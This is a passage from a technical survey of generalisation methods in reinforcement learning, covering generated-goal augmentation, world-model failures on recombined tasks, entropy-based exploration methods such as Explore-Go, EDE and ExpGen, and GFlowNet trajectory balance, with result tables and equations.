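The cloned policy always learns to imitate the recorded action, even if that action was not the best first step towards the generated goal. But actions that are more likely to lead to a goal appear with it more often. If all goals came from a perfect model, the policy would choose action $a$ with a probability proportional to $\beta(a|s)\,m^{\beta}(g|s,a)$, where $m^\beta$ is the density of the successor measure. Suppose two actions are equally common in the data, and the density at the goal is four times as high after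 the first. The policy then picks the first action 80% of the time. Lawson and colleagues prove that this amounts to one round of policy improvement over the recorded behaviour, which is less than finding the best policy.

Unlike cluster-based goal augmentation, this method can switch between trajectories any number of times. The researchers tested it in four point mazes from OGBench, the benchmark for stitching, training only on short trajectories. The fourth maze contains portals that send the agent to a random exit. The table shows the percentage of successful trials.

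| Method | Medium | Large | Giant | Portals | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, no augmentation | 55 | 26 | 0 | 44 | 31 |
| Cloning + one-step rollouts | 94 | 51 | 0 | 40 | 46 |
| Cloning + recorded-future model | 70 | 28 | 0 | 48 | 37 |
| Cloning + plain TD model | 96 | 40 | 0 | 45 | 45 |
| Cloning + TD-Aug | 99 | 97 | 54 | 66 | 79 |
| GCIQL | 74 | 40 | 0 | 27 | 35 |
| QRL | 88 | 89 | 54 | 2 | 58 |

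One-step rollouts predicted what the recorded agents would do next. They worked nearly as well as TD-Aug in the medium maze but did not help in the giant one, as one would expect if errors compound. The first version of the one-step model took only the current state as input, so after the first action it had no information about the agent's direction. Adding the last few states to the input improved it. Cluster-based augmentation averaged 50%, slightly more than one-step rollouts.

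The comparison is not perfectly even, because TD-Aug's model predicted 500 steps ahead on average and the alternatives 100. The recorded-future and plain TD models used the shorter distance because they did worse with longer ones. The giant-maze result is also uncertain, with a standard deviation of 17 points over three training runs, and QRL matched it without generating any data.

TD-Aug compared less favourably with other methods when the agent saw images. Here the world model predicted a compressed code of 50 numbers for each image. In two ant mazes, TD-Aug raised the average success rate of cloning from 29% to 56%, but HIQL, which learns values by TD and picks subgoals, reached 69%. In the larger maze, TD-Aug reached only 28%.

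The manipulation tests used simulated arms that moved cubes or pressed buttons. Ordinary cloning succeeded in 44% of trials after training on long recordings of many actions in sequence, but in 13% when each recording contained only one action, such as moving one cube. With the single-action recordings, TD-Aug raised success to 52%, while GCIQL reached 29% and HIQL 2%.

Generated goals can also improve value estimates. CRL normally learns values from recorded future states, and it averaged 4% in the point mazes. Training its value function partly on goals from TD-Aug's model, without changing its policy training, raised the average to 36%.

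### Generating the connecting steps

TD-Aug generates only goals, so the policy still trains on recorded states and actions. *ASTRO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also generates the missing steps. It takes a segment of a recorded trajectory and searches elsewhere in the data for a target state that should be a set number of steps away. It measures how far away a state is with a learned distance, similar to the one in Graph-Assisted Stitching, so it does not pick a target that is nearby but behind a wall.

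A planner then proposes a sequence of actions to bridge the gap. A second model predicts the whole sequence of states that would result, and the method calculates

$$\delta=\lVert \tau_{\text{wanted}}-\tau_{\text{predicted}}\rVert^2,$$

the squared difference between the wanted states and the predicted ones. The planner receives $\delta$ as an input and revises its actions over several rounds. The finished trajectory uses the states that the model predicts for the final actions, and joins the dataset for ordinary offline reinforcement learning.

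Across OGBench and D4RL tasks, the method raised the average score from 36.1 to 45.5 with IQL and from 55.5 to 65.7 with FQL, another offline method. DiffStitch, an earlier stitching method, averaged 39.0 with IQL and 58.9 with FQL. In the large ant maze, scores roughly doubled with both algorithms. In the giant maze, which has the longest routes, IQL stayed at 0 and FQL rose only from 5.3 to 10.4.

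Yu and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed on four difficult tasks, where FQL alone averaged 18.6 and the full method 36.8. The average was 24.6 with random targets and 31.8 with well-chosen targets but no feedback from $\delta$, so choosing a reachable target seems to matter more than refining the route to it. The feedback also made the generated trajectories more realistic, reducing the share that violated the environment's dynamics in the large ant maze from 12.3% to 5.3%.

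### World models that ignore the action

Generated experience is useful only if the model predicts correctly when familiar states and actions occur in new combinations. In October 2026, Nam, Mahajan and colleagues tested this in *AnyGoal* and found frequent failures.

Expert data give a model little reason to learn what actions do. If an expert with policy $\pi_E$ always takes the same action in a given state, then the predictor

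$$\hat T(s,a)=T(s,\pi_E(s))$$

fits the data perfectly while ignoring the action $a$ that it receives. Here $T(s,a)$ is the true next state. In Push-T, for example, an agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target position. When the expert is far from the block, it moves towards it, so a model can learn that the agent always approaches the block. A planner that uses this model to steer away from the block will get the wrong predictions. This is the world-model version of policy confounding.

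To look for this shortcut, the researchers replaced the recorded action in each state with nine alternatives and measured how much the model's internal representation changed. It changed less where the expert's behaviour was most predictable. This fits the explanation but does not prove it, since a small change in the representation can still produce a correct prediction.

The benchmark has eight new tasks derived from four familiar ones. Models were trained only on the original four. In one new task, the agent has to avoid a T-shaped block and reach a corner. Others require it to push the block away from its usual target or to pull a peg out of a slot instead of inserting it. For each separate factor, such as the hand's position, the block's angle or the action, at least 95% of test values had to lie where the training data were reasonably dense, and nearly all had to fall within the recorded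 range, so that only the combinations were rare or new.

In some tests, the model received the true positions and angles instead of images, so image-processing errors could not affect the result. The agent then used the model to search for a sequence of 25 actions that would end close to the goal. The table shows the range over three types of model. The error ratio is the prediction error over five steps divided by the error on the original task.

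| New task | Success on original (%) | Success on new (%) | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Free movement* | | | |
| New route through two rooms | 99–100 | 100 | 0.01–1.0 |
| Avoid the block | 89–93 | 99–100 | 1.2–1.3 |
| Avoid the peg | 71–74 | 81–92 | 0.1–1.5 |
| Move the arm without the cube | 21–30 | 58–95 | 0.1–30 |
| *Contact with objects* | | | |
| Stack the block on the target | 89–93 | 54–71 | 70–476 |
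| Push the block away | 89–93 | 76–81 | 13–52 |
| Extract the peg | 71–74 | 17–25 | 4–54 |
| Grasp the cube diagonally | 21–30 | 11–19 | 0.6–1,026 |

Planning performance stayed about the same or improved when the agent only had to move through free space. When it had to handle objects, success fell and prediction errors often rose 10- to 1,000-fold. Two of the three models also made errors 14 and 30 times larger when the arm moved without the cube, yet planning improved, probably because many paths lead to a goal in free space. On the diagonal grasp, one model's error fell to 0.6 times its value on the original task, but that value was already about 1,000 times that of the other models.

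The ratios look large partly because the original errors were small. The new tasks may also differ in difficulty, and no model was trained on them to show what success rate was achievable. The diagonal grasp is a borderline case of recombination because the gripper touches the cube's edges instead of its faces, which is a new kind of contact.

Among the models that worked from images, LeWorldModel succeeded in 85% of trials on the original task but 27% when it had to avoid the block. The Sensorimotor World Model, which uses a similar network but is also trained to infer the agent's action from two successive states, succeeded in 85% of trials on both tasks. This extra training may have kept it from ignoring the action, but it did not solve the contact problem, since the model's success rate fell to 32% when it had to stack the block.

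### When recombination can work

The difference between free movement and contact has a possible explanation in how many things affect each part of the next state. Nam and colleagues write the next value of factor $k$ as

$$z_{k,t+1}=T_{k,r}(u_{k,t}),$$

where $r$ is the type of interaction, such as free movement or grasping, and $u_{k,t}$ contains only the parts of the state and action that affect this factor. They call a mechanism sparse if $u_{k,t}$ is small. A combination can be new as a whole while every $u_{k,t}$ is familiar.

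Suppose a hand and a block can each be in ten positions and there are four actions, giving 400 combinations. When the hand moves freely, its next position depends only on its current position and the action, so 40 combinations are enough to learn how it moves. During contact, the block's next position depends on both positions and the action, and a new combination may have an outcome unlike any in the data.

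The paper proves that if every $u_{k,t}$ in the test also occurred in training under the same type of interaction, the total error is at most

$$\sqrt{\sum_k \epsilon_{k,r}^2},$$

where $\epsilon_{k,r}$ is the largest error of the learned mechanism for factor $k$ on its training inputs. This assumes that the model has found the right mechanisms and can tell which type of interaction is taking place. Expert data do not guarantee either, as the predictor that ignores actions shows.

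How an agent observes its environment can affect how well a learned model predicts in new places. Mesbah and Wu (2026), in *Before We Adapt*, trained two kinds of world model in one room of a four-room grid and tested them in the others. When the models received the agent's coordinates and direction, errors grew in the new rooms because the coordinates were new, even where movement worked the same way. Errors stayed much more stable when the models received distances to nearby obstacles, and combining both gave intermediate results. The distances were a favourable choice for this test, whereas a robot's camera images mix useful information with irrelevant detail.

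### Predicting and preventing hallucination

Researchers call a model's prediction a hallucination when it looks plausible but departs from what the environment would do. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) studied hallucinations in a 350-million-parameter video world model trained on 200 simulated tasks. Sometimes the model misread the scene before predicting anything, for example by replacing the walls of a new maze with those of a training maze. Sometimes it ignored the action. In other cases the predicted scene became wrong during a rollout, as when the ball in Pong jumped back into play after a point.

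They argue that all of these failures come mainly from poor coverage, and they developed three warning signals that need no correct answers:

- **Round-trip error.** The model turns its predicted state $\hat z$ into an image, encodes the image again and measures the difference, $\lVert\hat z-\mathrm{Enc}(\mathrm{Dec}(\hat z))\rVert$.
- **Instability.** The model refines each prediction in several small steps, and the signal measures how much the prediction still changes in the later ones.
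- **Disagreement.** The model makes several predictions from different random noise, and the signal measures how much they vary.

Fast-moving scenes raise all three signals, so each is divided by the amount of motion. On 9,000 held-out sequences, each signal had a rank correlation of about 0.8 in magnitude with rollout quality. The signals also detected when the model ignored an action better than simple baselines did. However, a model that confidently predicts the expert's usual next state could in principle score well on all three. *MEND* (2026) uses a detector to find suspicious parts of a predicted scene, then corrects only those parts.

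Rebalancing the existing data across tasks prevented some hallucinations. The 20 tasks with the most video made up 26% of the dataset's frames, and the 20 with the least made up only 0.7%. Hansen and Wang continued training the model but sampled every task with equal probability. They measured sensitivity to actions by dividing the model's error with shuffled actions by its error with the correct ones, so a ratio near 1 means that actions barely affect the model's predictions. The new sampling raised this ratio by 0.29. Extra training of the prediction network with ordinary sampling raised it by only 0.02, so the longer training does not explain the improvement.

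For ten new tasks, the researchers used the model to choose what data to collect. The model predicted the results of several candidate action sequences, and the agent used the real simulator to carry out the one with the highest round-trip error. After collecting 50 trajectories per task, the researchers trained the model on them, and the agent used it to plan. On a scale from 0 to 1, the agent scored 0.325, compared with 0.276 before any new data. Training on 50 trajectories of random actions instead gave 0.228, while expert demonstrations and human play each gave 0.362. These averages come from only three test episodes per task, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The method also requires further interaction with the environment.

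## Exploration and entropy maximisation

Augmentation and most world-model methods work from the trajectories an agent already has. An agent that can still act in its environment can also gather more varied experience. It can explore during training to learn about more states, or at test time when it does not know what to do.

### Action entropy and state entropy

Entropy measures how evenly a probability distribution is spread. Researchers use the word for two different objectives in reinforcement learning. The action entropy of a policy in state $s$ is

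$$\mathcal H\big(\pi(\cdot|s)\big)=-\sum_a \pi(a|s)\log\pi(a|s).$$

A policy's action entropy in a given state is zero if it always takes the same action there and highest if all actions are equally likely. SAC rewards action entropy at every step, and PPO often adds a small bonus for it. Entropy-regularised training is closely related to GFlowNets, which build objects with probability proportional to reward.

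State entropy concerns where the agent goes. Let $d_\pi(s)$ be the average share of an episode's $T$ steps that the agent spends in state $s$:

$$d_\pi(s)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Pr(s_t=s\,|\,\pi),\qquad \mathcal H(d_\pi)=-\sum_s d_\pi(s)\log d_\pi(s).$$

An agent with high action entropy can still explore little of its environment. Suppose an agent starts at the left end of a corridor with 101 cells, and each episode lasts 100 steps. If it steps left or right with equal probability, its action entropy is as high as possible, but it often retraces its steps and visits only about a dozen cells per episode. It would need 10,100 steps on average to reach the far end. If it always steps right, its action entropy is zero and it visits every cell in one episode.

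Action entropy can also be high when the actions have the same effect. Procgen agents choose among 15 actions, but Keshari found that only 4 to 11 of them have distinct effects, depending on the game. Between 32% and 66% of the trained policies' action entropy came from spreading probability over actions that did the same thing.

A policy can have high state entropy averaged over many episodes and still explore poorly in each one. Mutti, De Santi and Restelli (2022), in *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration*, describe an agent that starts between two rooms and has just enough time to explore both. If it sees only its current position, it can do no better than choose a room at random each time it is in the middle. When both rooms are equally likely, its visits are even on average, but it explores the same room twice in half of its episodes. An agent that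 remembers where it has been can explore both rooms every time. Mutti and colleagues prove that maximising the expected entropy within a single episode requires memory in general, and that finding the best policy with memory is NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm is unlikely to exist.

### Estimating state entropy from images

Counting visits works in a small grid, but a game or a robot camera rarely produces exactly the same image twice. A common alternative measures how far each state is from its neighbours. If $s_t^{k}$ is the $k$-th nearest state to $s_t$ in the same episode, then, apart from constants, the entropy is approximately

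$$\hat{\mathcal H}=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\lVert s_t-s_t^{k}\rVert.$$

States that lie far apart indicate that the agent has explored widely. The entropy estimate is a sum over steps, so each term can serve as the reward for its step, and any reinforcement learning algorithm can maximise that reward. A state at distance 10 from its neighbour gives a reward of $\log 10\approx2.3$, and a state at distance 1 gives a reward of 0.

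Zisselman and colleagues trained Procgen agents this way with PPO. They compared each image only with earlier ones from the same episode, and shrank the images from 64 to 21 pixels across to reduce computation. In Maze, the agent learned to visit every cell it could reach except the goal, because reaching the goal would end the episode and stop the rewards. Distance between images is a rough measure of exploration, because an image can also change when other objects move while the agent stands still.

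The same principle can apply to whole behaviours. *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that collects data by choosing the behaviours rarest in its replay buffer.

### Why states off the best route matter

An agent that faces only one environment, from one starting state, does not need to know how to act in states that its best policy never visits. This changes when the test differs from training. *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu, 2023) demonstrates this on a 5-by-5 grid. The agent trained to reach a goal in one corner from an adjacent corner, and was then tested from the corner diagonally opposite the goal.

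They used Q-learning with a table, so no network could generalise between states. One version of the agent took random actions with a certain probability. The other chose the action with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a)+c\,\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N(s,a)}},$$

where $t$ is the number of steps so far, $N(s,a)$ counts how often the agent has tried action $a$ in state $s$, and $c$ sets the strength of the bonus. Both versions quickly learned the best route from the training start. From the test start, the version with the bonus reliably found the best route, while the version with random actions did worse and varied widely between runs. Jiang and colleagues tuned each version for its test return, so poor settings are an unlikely explanation.

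The test start in this grid was a reachable context, since the agent could have visited that state in training. *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer, 2023) defines a state as reachable if some sequence of actions from a training start leads to it with non-zero probability, whether or not the agent ever takes those actions. A policy that acts optimally in every reachable state is therefore optimal in every reachable context, even if it is a lookup table. No such guarantee exists for unreachable contexts, such as a maze with a new layout.

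To see whether exploration helps in both reachable and unreachable states, they trained DQN agents from 40 starting states in a four-room grid. They gradually reduced the share of random actions, over periods ranging from the first 50,000 training steps to all 500,000. The replay buffer kept every step, so longer exploration always made its contents more diverse. Performance in training hardly changed, but agents that explored for longer acted optimally in a larger share of the reachable states and did better from new reachable starts. They also did better in unreachable states, where the doorways were in new positions.

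### The four coloured contexts

The benefit in unreachable contexts needs another explanation, because exploration cannot show the agent those states. Weltevrede and colleagues offer one in their 2026 paper on irrelevant states, using a small cross-shaped grid. The goal is in the centre, and each arm is two cells long. In each of four training contexts, the agent starts at the end of a different arm and the background has a different colour. The test uses a white background, which never occurs in training.

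Along the best paths, the background colour perfectly predicts the best action. For example, if the background is always blue when the agent starts at the top, a network can learn to move down whenever it sees blue and ignore the agent's position. This is much like policy confounding, since the correlation holds only on the paths of a trained agent.

The ends of neighbouring arms are connected, so an agent that wanders can reach every arm in every context. The eight non-goal cells and four colours give 32 reachable states, and the best paths pass through only eight of them. Every colour occurs equally often with every best action across all 32 states, so a network that has to act correctly in all of them can no longer rely on colour alone. It is more likely to learn to use position, which also works on white.

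Ordinary PPO solved all four training contexts but did not consistently reach the goal on a white background. An agent that began each training episode with up to eight random steps learned more slowly but did much better in this test. The additional states work like data augmentation because they include the same position in several colours with the same correct action. Unlike augmenting recorded data, this approach does not require knowing beforehand that colour is irrelevant.

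### More states but worse values

This argument assumes that the agent learns the correct action in the additional states. Q-learning may fail to do so because its targets can depend on guessed values for actions the agent has never tried, as in offline learning. An exploring agent visits many states without following a good policy from them to the goal, so many of its targets are inaccurate.

Weltevrede and colleagues measured this in Four Rooms, training on 200 contexts and testing on 200 unreachable ones. Adding a small share of random transitions to DQN's replay buffer left training performance almost unchanged and slightly improved test performance, but it increased the average error of the Q-values over all reachable states. They suggest that the additional states weaken false correlations, while their wrong target values create new ones. In the coloured grid, for instance, fitting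 a wrong value for one position on a blue background forces the network to learn a combination of position and colour that is irrelevant elsewhere.

### Explore-Go

Their method, Explore-Go, tries to provide varied states and accurate values together. Each training episode has two phases:

1. Draw a number $k$ at random between 0 and a maximum $K$. For $k$ steps, follow a policy that explores and ignores the task's reward.
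2. Treat the resulting state as the start of a new episode. The agent now pursues the reward as usual, and trains only on this second phase.

The agent thus practises reaching the goal from many states, which gives it better targets than isolated random steps. The method also works with on-policy algorithms such as PPO, because all the training data come from the current policy and only the starting states have changed. Explore-Go reaches its starting states by acting, whereas the relay-test remedy restores an agent's old states in a simulator.

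In Four Rooms, Explore-Go improved results in unreachable contexts with both DQN and PPO. The comparison included exploratory steps in the total step count, so the agents did better despite training on less data. When the experimenters also trained DQN on the exploratory steps, value errors rose and test performance fell. Explore-Go also helped in a first-person maze where the goal had four possible positions in training and 14 in testing.

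Results elsewhere were weaker. On two simulated control tasks with numerical observations, the advantage was small and may have been due to chance. With images, performance clearly improved on one of the two. In *Explore-Go*, Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2024) had earlier tested the method with PPO on the 16 Procgen games. They found no significant difference in 11 games, possible improvements in three and possible losses in two. They suspect that their exploration policy did not reach sufficiently new states. In the three games where results may have improved, other objects move by themselves, so the scene changes even if the agent explores badly.

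A weak exploration policy also wastes experience. In Four Rooms, $K$ was 50, so the agent planned an average of 25 exploration steps per episode that it would not train on. Test results changed little when $K$ was 25 or 100, though very short phases should add little variety and very long ones should leave little time for the task. Most of the tests involved reaching a particular place or position, so it is unclear how well the method works for other kinds of task.

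### Exploring throughout training

Jiang and colleagues also developed exploration via distributional ensemble (EDE) for larger problems. EDE directs the agent to actions whose values the agent could learn more about. This requires separating epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data and shrinks with more experience, from aleatoric uncertainty, which remains however much data the agent collects. In Procgen, one source of aleatoric uncertainty is that similar screens can lead to different returns in different levels.

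EDE trains several output heads on a shared network. Each head predicts a range of possible returns for an action, in the form of quantiles. If $\theta_{ij}$ is quantile $j$ from head $i$, the estimate of epistemic uncertainty is

$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{epi}}(s,a)=\frac1{NM}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\big(\theta_{ij}(s,a)-\bar\theta_j(s,a)\big)^2,$$

where $M$ is the number of heads, $N$ the number of quantiles and $\bar\theta_j$ the average of quantile $j$ over the heads. Suppose every head predicts that an action returns 0 or 1 with equal probability. The return is uncertain, but the heads agree, so the action gets no exploration bonus.

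The agent picks the action with the highest $Q(s,a)+\beta\,\hat\sigma_{\text{epi}}(s,a)$. Several copies of the agent collect data in parallel, each with a different $\beta$, so some continue to explore after others have settled on a good policy. Jiang and colleagues call this temporally equalised exploration (TEE). It keeps adding varied data to the replay buffer until training ends.

On new Procgen levels, EDE's median score was almost three times that of QR-DQN, the value-based method it builds on. Removing either the uncertainty bonus or the varied $\beta$ worsened the results. Two methods that explored according to total uncertainty did worse than plain DQN, which suggests that exploring to reduce irreducible uncertainty wastes experience. In Crafter, a survival game that generates a new world for each episode, EDE scored 11.7%, compared with 4.3% for the Rainbow agent it modified. Crafter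 has no fixed set of training worlds, so this result shows faster learning across many worlds but does not measure the gap in performance between old and new ones. EDE's additional heads also require more computation.

Weltevrede and colleagues compared Explore-Go with TEE in Four Rooms. TEE explored a larger share of the possible states and actions, but its value estimates were less accurate and it did worse in unreachable contexts. Increasing DQN's exploration bonus had a similar effect. This supports the idea that accurate values matter as well as coverage of states and actions, but they acknowledge that their experiments do not fully separate the two effects. They tested only the TEE part of EDE, with visit counts in place of the ensemble. On Procgen, the full EDE has much stronger results than Explore-Go, although the two studies built on different base algorithms.

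### Uncertainty at test time

An agent may face a new level that it does not know how to solve, however thoroughly it explored in training. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that the best behaviour on such a level differs from the best behaviour in training. They imagine a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. It can look through every window, which works 95% of the time, or read a map that shows exactly where they are. The robot can learn to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so training favours the map. But if it misreads more than 5% of new maps, looking through the windows would work better in new zoos.

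They describe the problem as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent cannot see everything that determines what will happen. Let $\mathcal D$ be the training experience and $P(\mathcal M|\mathcal D)$ the probability of each environment $\mathcal M$ that might be the true one, given that experience. In the epistemic POMDP, every episode draws an environment from this distribution and does not reveal which one it is. If the initial beliefs behind $P$ are right, a policy's expected test return is

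$$J(\pi)=\mathbb E_{\mathcal M\sim P(\mathcal M|\mathcal D)}\big[J_{\mathcal M}(\pi)\big],$$

where $J_{\mathcal M}(\pi)$ is its expected return in $\mathcal M$. The problem is partially observable even if the agent sees the whole screen, because what it lacks is knowledge of what the screen implies.

Ghosh and colleagues tested this with pictures of clothing. The agent guesses what a picture shows, losing one point for each wrong guess, until it is right. A trained DQN agent kept repeating its first answer even when that answer was wrong. Suppose an agent gives one label a probability of 0.64 and another 0.36, and an episode allows 20 guesses. The agent loses 7.2 points on average if it always guesses the first label, but only 0.36 if it switches to the other label after a wrong guess. An agent without memory cannot switch in this way. If the number of guesses is unlimited, its best strategy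 is to guess at random with probabilities proportional to the square roots of 0.64 and 0.36, which loses 0.96 points on average.

Randomness can therefore help at test time, which may be why Miner agents that sampled their actions did so much better than those that always took the most probable one. But the right amount of randomness depends on how uncertain the agent is, since it should search an unfamiliar maze but follow the route it knows in a familiar one. Ghosh and colleagues prove that a general bonus for action entropy can produce returns far below optimal, because the bonus does not depend on what the agent knows.

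The LEEP algorithm trains four policies on overlapping samples of the training levels. At test time, it gives each action the highest probability that any of the four assigns to it, then rescales these probabilities to add up to 1. Where the policies all strongly favour the same action, the combined policy does too. If one would always go left and another would always go right, the combined policy picks either with equal probability. A penalty during training discourages needless disagreement between the policies. LEEP beat PPO on new levels in three of the four Procgen games tested and matched it in the fourth. With only 50 training levels in Maze, PPO's test return ended up lower than before training, while LEEP's did not.

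### ExpGen

Random actions search a maze slowly, as the corridor example suggests. Zisselman and colleagues asked whether a policy trained to maximise state entropy would still explore well in new levels. They trained some agents to maximise state entropy and others to maximise the game's reward, using 200 levels for both, and measured each group's generalisation gap as a percentage.

| Game | Gap, state entropy | Gap, game reward |
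|---|---|---|
| Maze | 1.7 | 38.8 |
| Jumper | 8.5 | 27.5 |
| Miner | 4.3 | 13.1 |

Each column uses its own measure of success, so the percentages are not strictly comparable. The entropy-seeking agents' training scores were close to those of hand-written strategies such as following a wall, which suggests that the small gap does not simply reflect equally bad exploration everywhere. The researchers argue that a reward identifies one solution per level, which the network can memorise. Exploration does not depend on the reward's location, so the policy cannot memorise that location. It is still unknown whether exploration also copes better with changes in how an environment works.

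An agent that only explores does not solve the task. ExpGen therefore combines one exploration policy, which has memory, with ten policies that PPO trains separately to maximise reward. At each step of a test level:

1. Each of the ten policies proposes an action.
2. If enough of them agree, the agent takes that action.
3. If they do not, the exploration policy takes over for a random number of steps.

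Exploration may bring the agent to a state where the ten policies agree again. Its random duration stops the agent from moving back and forth forever between a state where they agree and one where they do not.

The table gives average scores on new levels. IDAAC separates policy learning from value learning and discourages the network from relying on features that identify a level. ExpGen can use IDAAC in place of PPO to train its ten policies.

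| Game | PPO | LEEP | ExpGen with PPO | IDAAC | ExpGen with IDAAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 5.6 | 6.6 | 8.3 | 5.6 | 7.8 |
| Heist | 2.4 | 4.5 | 7.4 | 3.5 | 7.2 |
| Jumper | 5.8 | 5.4 | 6.7 | 6.3 | 6.8 |
| Starpilot | 24.9 | 3.2 | 31.0 | 37.0 | 39.8 |
| Plunder | 7.8 | 4.4 | 5.5 | 23.3 | 23.6 |
| Dodgeball | 2.2 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 2.8 |

ExpGen solved 83% of new mazes, compared with 66% for LEEP, the best earlier method. These percentages are calculated from scores, with each solved maze worth 10 points. ExpGen helped most in Maze and Heist, where the agent has to find its way and a wrong turn mainly wastes time. In Plunder, a shooting game, adding exploration to PPO lowered the score, and nearly all of the success came from IDAAC. No method did well in Dodgeball.

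Zisselman and colleagues also trained a single policy on a weighted sum of the game's reward and the entropy reward. In Maze, the best weighting improved on PPO but did not match ExpGen. This may be because a single policy uses a fixed trade-off between the two rewards, whereas ExpGen switches to exploration only when its policies disagree.

### When exploration is possible

Explore-Go, EDE, LEEP and ExpGen all need further interaction with the training environments. LEEP and ExpGen need it because they train several policies, and ExpGen also has to train its exploration policy. Collecting this interaction takes little time or money in a simulator but can be slow and expensive on a real robot.

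Exploration must also be safe. An agent exploring a maze can turn back from a dead end, but one that walks into lava or drops a glass cannot undo the mistake. At test time, disagreement between policies may signal danger as well as ignorance, and ExpGen explores in either case. Zisselman and colleagues suggest also training an ensemble to estimate how much better or worse each action is than average, so that the agent can avoid actions likely to be harmful, but they did not test this.

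Exploring at test time also requires extra guesses or steps. If the agent in the clothing task had only one guess, it could not try another label after a mistake, and the task would be ordinary classification. Likewise, an agent that has just enough steps for the shortest route through a maze has none left for searching.

None of the training methods can be applied directly to a fixed dataset, which contains the environment's responses only to the recorded actions. An exploration bonus would draw an offline agent towards its least reliable value estimates, which it cannot correct. Pessimism does the opposite and subtracts a penalty for uncertainty:

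$$\underbrace{Q(s,a)+\beta\,\hat\sigma(s,a)}_{\text{exploring online}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\underbrace{Q(s,a)-\beta\,\hat\sigma(s,a)}_{\text{learning offline}}.$$

An offline learner can sample recorded states more evenly, but this adds no new states. It can also explore inside a world model, but the model is least reliable where exploration would be most informative. Ghosh and colleagues' analysis extends to offline learning because a fixed dataset is also consistent with several possible environments. An agent trained offline could therefore benefit from searching at test time, if it can learn from the data how to search and the test lets it act, observe the result and try again.

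## Sampling finished objects in proportion to reward

Exploration gives an agent varied experience, but some tasks also require varied results. A chemist looking for a drug would rather test many promising molecules than keep testing one, because the prediction that a molecule is promising may be wrong. Once an agent that maximises expected reward has found the highest-scoring molecule, it gains nothing by producing others. A GFlowNet instead samples molecules in proportion to reward, so one with a reward of 8 should appear four times as often as one with a reward of 2.

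Even a perfect fit to the objects an agent has seen in training leaves open how much probability the others should get.

### A bag of two blocks

Suppose an agent puts two blocks in a bag, and each block is red or blue. The states are the empty bag, the two bags with one block, and the three finished bags, which hold two red blocks, two blue blocks, or one of each. The mixed bag has two construction paths, because either colour can go in first, and the other finished bags have one each.

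If all three finished bags have a reward of 1, each should appear a third of the time. An agent that picks both colours at random builds the mixed bag half the time. The correct policy picks the first colour at random and repeats it with probability $2/3$. It builds the two-red bag with probability $1/2\times2/3=1/3$ and the mixed bag with probability $2\times1/2\times1/3=1/3$.

Tiapkin, Morozov and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL*, set out the condition that such a policy must satisfy. The forward policy $P_F(s'|s)$ chooses the next state, and a backward policy $P_B(s|s')$ gives a probability to each state that could have come before. A trajectory that builds object $x$ in $n$ steps is in balance if

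$$Z\prod_{t=1}^{n}P_F(s_t|s_{t-1})=R(x)\prod_{t=1}^{n}P_B(s_{t-1}|s_t).$$

This is the trajectory balance condition. If we add up both sides over all the paths to $x$, the left side becomes $Z$ times the probability of building $x$, and the right side becomes $R(x)$ because the backward probabilities of the paths add up to 1. The agent therefore builds $x$ with probability $R(x)/Z$. These probabilities add up to 1 over all objects, so $Z$ must be the sum of all rewards. In the example, $Z=3$, and each path to the mixed bag has $3\times1/2\times1/3=1/2$ on the left and $1\times1/2$ on the right.

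Nobody can add up the rewards of trillions of molecules, so the network learns $Z$ along with the policy. The training loss is the square of the logarithm of the ratio of the left side to the right. A related method, detailed balance, applies a similar condition to each step. It also learns a flow $F(s)$ for every state $s$. In a perfect solution, $F(s)$ is $Z$ times the probability of passing through $s$.

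### The same policy from a modified reward

Tiapkin and colleagues prove that entropy-regularised reinforcement learning, which rewards action entropy as SAC does, yields the same policy as a GFlowNet if the backward policy $P_B$ is fixed, the entropy weight is 1 and there is no discounting. The reward must be $\log P_B(s|s')$ for each building step and $\log R(x)$ for the finished object.

Construction involves no chance apart from the policy's own choices. In such an environment, the best entropy-regularised policy follows each trajectory with probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward, which here is

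$$\exp\Big(\log R(x)+\sum_t\log P_B(s_{t-1}|s_t)\Big)=R(x)\prod_t P_B(s_{t-1}|s_t).$$

This is the right side of the balance condition. The step rewards correct for the number of paths. Without them, both paths to the mixed bag would count in full, and the agent would build it half the time. If every object has only one path, each step reward is $\log 1=0$ and no correction is needed.

The equivalence lets researchers train these policies with existing algorithms. On a molecule task, Tiapkin and colleagues found that a variant of DQN discovered a larger number of distinct groups of high-reward molecules than policies trained with three standard GFlowNet losses. *Optimizing Backward Policies in GFlowNets via Trajectory Likelihood Maximization* (2024) describes how the balance losses follow from path consistency learning, an older entropy-regularised method. FlowRL applies reward-proportional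 training to language models.

The optimal Q-value of a building step equals the logarithm of the flow along it, so an unexplored branch causes much the same difficulty as an untried action in Q-learning.

### Four objects, one of them unseen

Suppose there are four objects with one path each, so that all backward probabilities are 1. The agent has seen A, B and C, which have rewards of 1, 2 and 1. It has never seen D, which has a reward of 4. Balance on the three seen paths requires probabilities of $1/Z$, $2/Z$ and $1/Z$, and D gets whatever remains, $1-4/Z$. Any $Z$ of at least 4 fits the seen paths exactly:

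| $Z$ | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 5 | 1/5 | 2/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| 8 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| 16 | 1/16 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 3/4 |

The training loss is zero in every row, but only $Z=8$ is correct. More trajectories that end in A, B or C cannot help, but a single one that ends in D would be enough, because balance on that path requires $Z-4=4$. Without it, the answer depends on the network's inductive bias, meaning the solutions it tends to learn when several fit the data.

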